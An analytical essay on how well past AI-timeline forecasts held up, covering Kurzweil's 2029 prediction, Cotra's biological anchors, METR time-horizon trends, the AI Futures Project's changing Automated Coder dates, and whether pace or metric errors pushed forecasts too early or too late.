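In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) calls this perhaps the most famous forecast to start from what the brain can do. Kurzweil extended a trend in computing power to forecast something different, the ability to do what people do.

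Developers had that much computing power well before 2029. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, perform 10^16 16-bit operations a second. Erdil puts the brain at only 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 30 years of learning, or about a billion seconds, comes to 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs passed this figure in about 2023.

Yet AI models still do worse than people on some tasks that call for judgment, as Newsroom America reported in November 2026. Erdil concluded in 2025 that AI's algorithms were still inferior to the brain's in many domains, and a trend line for computing power doesn't track algorithms. Human-level AI may still arrive in 2029, but not because hardware first becomes powerful enough that year.

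### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" extended the trend in effective compute instead. She estimated how much effective compute developers would need to train a human-level AI and how soon they could afford it. She averaged several guesses at the amount needed, including one that starts from the computing done by a human brain. The resulting date was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses an analysis by John Crox to compare the assumed growth rates with later data. The forecast for physical compute below follows from the other two.

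| Yearly growth | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The growth involved is roughly a trillionfold, which takes 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the later one. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two rates.

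Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain a year. She lowered the rate, partly because she thought narrow tasks with clear scores would exaggerate progress. The AlexNet task actually understated progress, because by 2019 researchers had already made the easy improvements at that level, while there was still much to gain at the frontier.

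About two-thirds of the shortfall in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic efficiency came from measuring progress at AlexNet's performance level, and the other third came from her downward adjustment. The first is a metric error, because that level stayed fixed while the frontier moved on to harder tasks. Both errors made the forecast date too late.

When Crox put the later growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour because 2030 matches current opinion. Matching current opinion is a weak test, since that opinion is itself a forecast. The growth rates can already be checked, but nobody can check the estimated requirement for human-level AI until such an AI exists.

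*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the method itself failed. One anchor was the computing done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10^45 FLOP, most of it in nematode worms. Averaging such numbers helps only if the procedure behind them is sound. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the most plausible one gives nearly the same date on its own.

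The critique's better point is that a forecast tying ability to training compute misses the gain reasoning models made by writing more before they answer. GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that the gain from writing more was worth about two years of progress and can't be repeated often, because long answers soon cost more than human labour.

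### METR's working month

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach that length in about 2030. They were forecasting the automation of real software projects.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. At the forecast pace, the best horizon in November 2026 would have been about eight hours. Faisal cites a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which is five times the forecast and about 16 months ahead of schedule.

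Changes in the task set explain little of this miss. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 5.2-fold on TH1 and 5.3-fold on TH1.1. The effect of the switch to TH2 is unknown. If it raised the latest horizon by 55%, as TH1.1 did for GPT-5, it would account for about a quarter of the miss, and the rest would come from misjudging how fast the horizon would grow.

Some forecasters expected the faster pace to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated recent growth at tenfold a year but predicted a return to the old rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

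Commenters on that article thought they already saw one in the 80% horizon, which seemed to have returned to its earlier slope while the 50% horizon grew faster. Part of that difference came from the penalty that METR removed from its fit in March. The penalty had raised strong models' 50% horizons and generally lowered 80% horizons.

### One assumption, two decades

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group later built a model to forecast when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's original version extended METR's time horizon trend to the length the group thought AI would need to reach that point.

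The date depends heavily on whether successive doublings take less and less time. In the invented example below, the first doubling takes five months.

| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 17 months | 80 months |
| As long as the last | 15 months | 50 months |
| 10% shorter than the last | 14 months | 33 months |
| 20% shorter than the last | 12 months | 22 months |

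The four cases are at most five months apart after three doublings, a gap that noisy data could easily hide, but almost five years apart after ten. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many fit into 50 months. In the project's model, which measures doublings against effective compute instead of time, the assumption about how doublings change in length can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

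The argument for shortening is that an AI able to do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon, so the line must eventually curve upwards. But Cotra points out on Planned Obsolescence that if long projects consist mostly of shorter ones, horizons measured in one person's hours should start to grow faster than exponentially at about the level models reached in early 2026. The line would then curve upwards because of the unit, even if ability kept growing at the same pace.

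### The project's changing dates

Around the start of 2026, the project moved its dates later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the project now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Within months, the dates were moving earlier. The table shows the median dates for the Automated Coder from two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

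| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change, including new models and the switch to TH1.1, which by itself steepens the trend. Kokotajlo also cut the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgment alone removes 1.6 doublings, which at his estimate of four months each brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total shift.

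By August the group had begun to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. They prefer to extend coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20:

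months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

This gives May 2028. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves to 2030. The result is less sensitive than the horizon method's, but its main input, the uplift, is less certain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, engineers' estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR's study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low.

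In the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. This is a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had put the researcher milestone at even odds before 2029. Comparing his November 2027 date for the Automated Coder with the new headline shows little change because the headline now refers to a harder milestone.

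The biggest reason for the revision was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. In its most aggressive forecast, the forecasting group had given less than a 4% chance to as much AI-driven acceleration as it now infers from that finding. If the finding is right, the August dates were too late because the group underestimated the pace of progress. But METR relied partly on Anthropic's own capability index. If new benchmarks made that index rise too fast, the November dates are too early.

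### A forecast of 24 hours

Even a short extrapolation can be hard to score, as Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows. On 14 January she predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she called her forecast much too conservative.

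The number itself was weak evidence, because its interval was very wide and METR soon corrected recent horizons downwards. At two doublings a year, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach 38 hours by the end of the year, well above Cotra's median. But without the tasks whose problem statements are public, METR's estimate for the same model is 7 hours 11 minutes, which would reach 23 hours, almost exactly in line with her January forecast.

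Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either. She gave more weight to the model's success, at least some of the time, on 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and to reports that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. She raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

If the November figure of about 40 hours is right, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, or less than three months of progress at the latest pace. The revised guess is too high by a factor of at least 2.5, or nearly five months, with a few weeks of the year left. The January forecast is therefore closer so far. Neither error is much evidence about her judgment, because the 40 hours come from a new task set and the level of any horizon is so uncertain.

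A forecast of this kind can be scored fairly only if it names the task set, statistical method and success rate in advance. Doubling times are safer to score than levels because they changed far less in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. A new task set can still change them.

### The case for extending the line

Moore's law outlasted many predictions of its end. Transistor counts doubled about every 25 months from 1971 to 2020, through the roadmap's "Red Brick Wall" and the end of Dennard scaling. Extending the line did not require knowing how factories would print ever finer circuits, and a forecaster who insisted on knowing would probably have stopped it too soon. Some obstacles grew while others disappeared, and over long periods these changes roughly offset each other.

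A more detailed model isn't necessarily better than a simple trend line, because each extra assumption, such as the rate at which doublings shorten, can introduce an error larger than the one it corrects. Critics of the simple line also have to explain why it should bend now when it didn't at the last predicted obstacle.

Recent AI forecasts support this view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18.

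| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
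| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between that trend and the old one. He also read benchmark scores on a linear scale. On the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can soon turn into high ones. He would have done better to extend the recent trend, using the S-shaped curve for benchmark scores.

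This is strong evidence against discounting a trend just because its result sounds extreme, but weaker evidence for any particular line, because the starting year still matters. Kwa and colleagues also extended a straight line, but it rose too slowly because it began in 2019.

### When the line holds but its meaning fails

Most of the misses on Todd's list concern revenue or tests that a computer can grade. He notes that most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Someone who correctly extended the benchmark lines but read them as a forecast for the whole economy would have been wrong.

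The verdict on *AI 2027* also depends on which measure the grader picks and when the grading is done. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of the prediction. The project replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, against $38 billion for the scenario's largest company. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI-driven acceleration is also now five months ahead of the scenario.

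Extrapolating from existing abilities also leaves out new ones. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and extended their answers to a date at least a century away. Erdil gives a more recent example, Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output in ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models can affect 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that 23% of those are worth automating, and that each automated task becomes about 15% cheaper. The calculation works like a price index with a fixed basket, because it leaves out tasks that AI learns to do later. Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but not for those it can't yet do at all. AI hasn't had large economic effects so far, so Acemoglu's estimate hasn't failed yet.

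Some forecasters suspect that the time horizon is more like clock speed than transistor counts. Forecasts of 10-gigahertz processors failed, although chips kept improving in other ways. The time horizon could also flatten if training on checkable tasks stops producing gains, even as models get better at work that METR's tasks don't cover.

The opposite failure is at least as plausible, since the horizon could rise sharply once AI agents learn to split long projects into short tasks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that horizons would become much less meaningful beyond one month at 80% reliability. The AI Futures Project's original model relied on horizons most heavily near that range.

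### Which way the errors pushed

| Forecast | Error about pace | Error from the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2029 | Developers had the hardware sooner: date too late | Computing power omits algorithms: date too early |
| Biological anchors, 2050s | Physical compute grew faster, and Cotra lowered the algorithmic rate: date too late | AlexNet understated algorithmic progress: date too late |
| METR's working month, about 2030 | Horizons doubled faster: date too late | Checkable tasks overstate ability at messier work: date too early for real projects |
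| Cotra, 24 hours | Probably too low | Task set and fit: either direction |
| AI Futures Project, 2027 | Not yet known | Anthropic's index may overstate the acceleration: date too early |

The known errors about pace nearly all made forecasts too cautious, while metric errors mostly made them too optimistic, with AlexNet as the clear exception. A forecaster who has been too slow several times will naturally shorten the doubling time. That corrects the date at which the line reaches a given value, but if the metric also overstates ability at real work, the correction removes an error that had been offsetting the overstatement. METR's trend line may now reach tasks of one working month in mid-2027, yet AI's ability to do a month of ordinary software work could still arrive closer to the original date of 2030.
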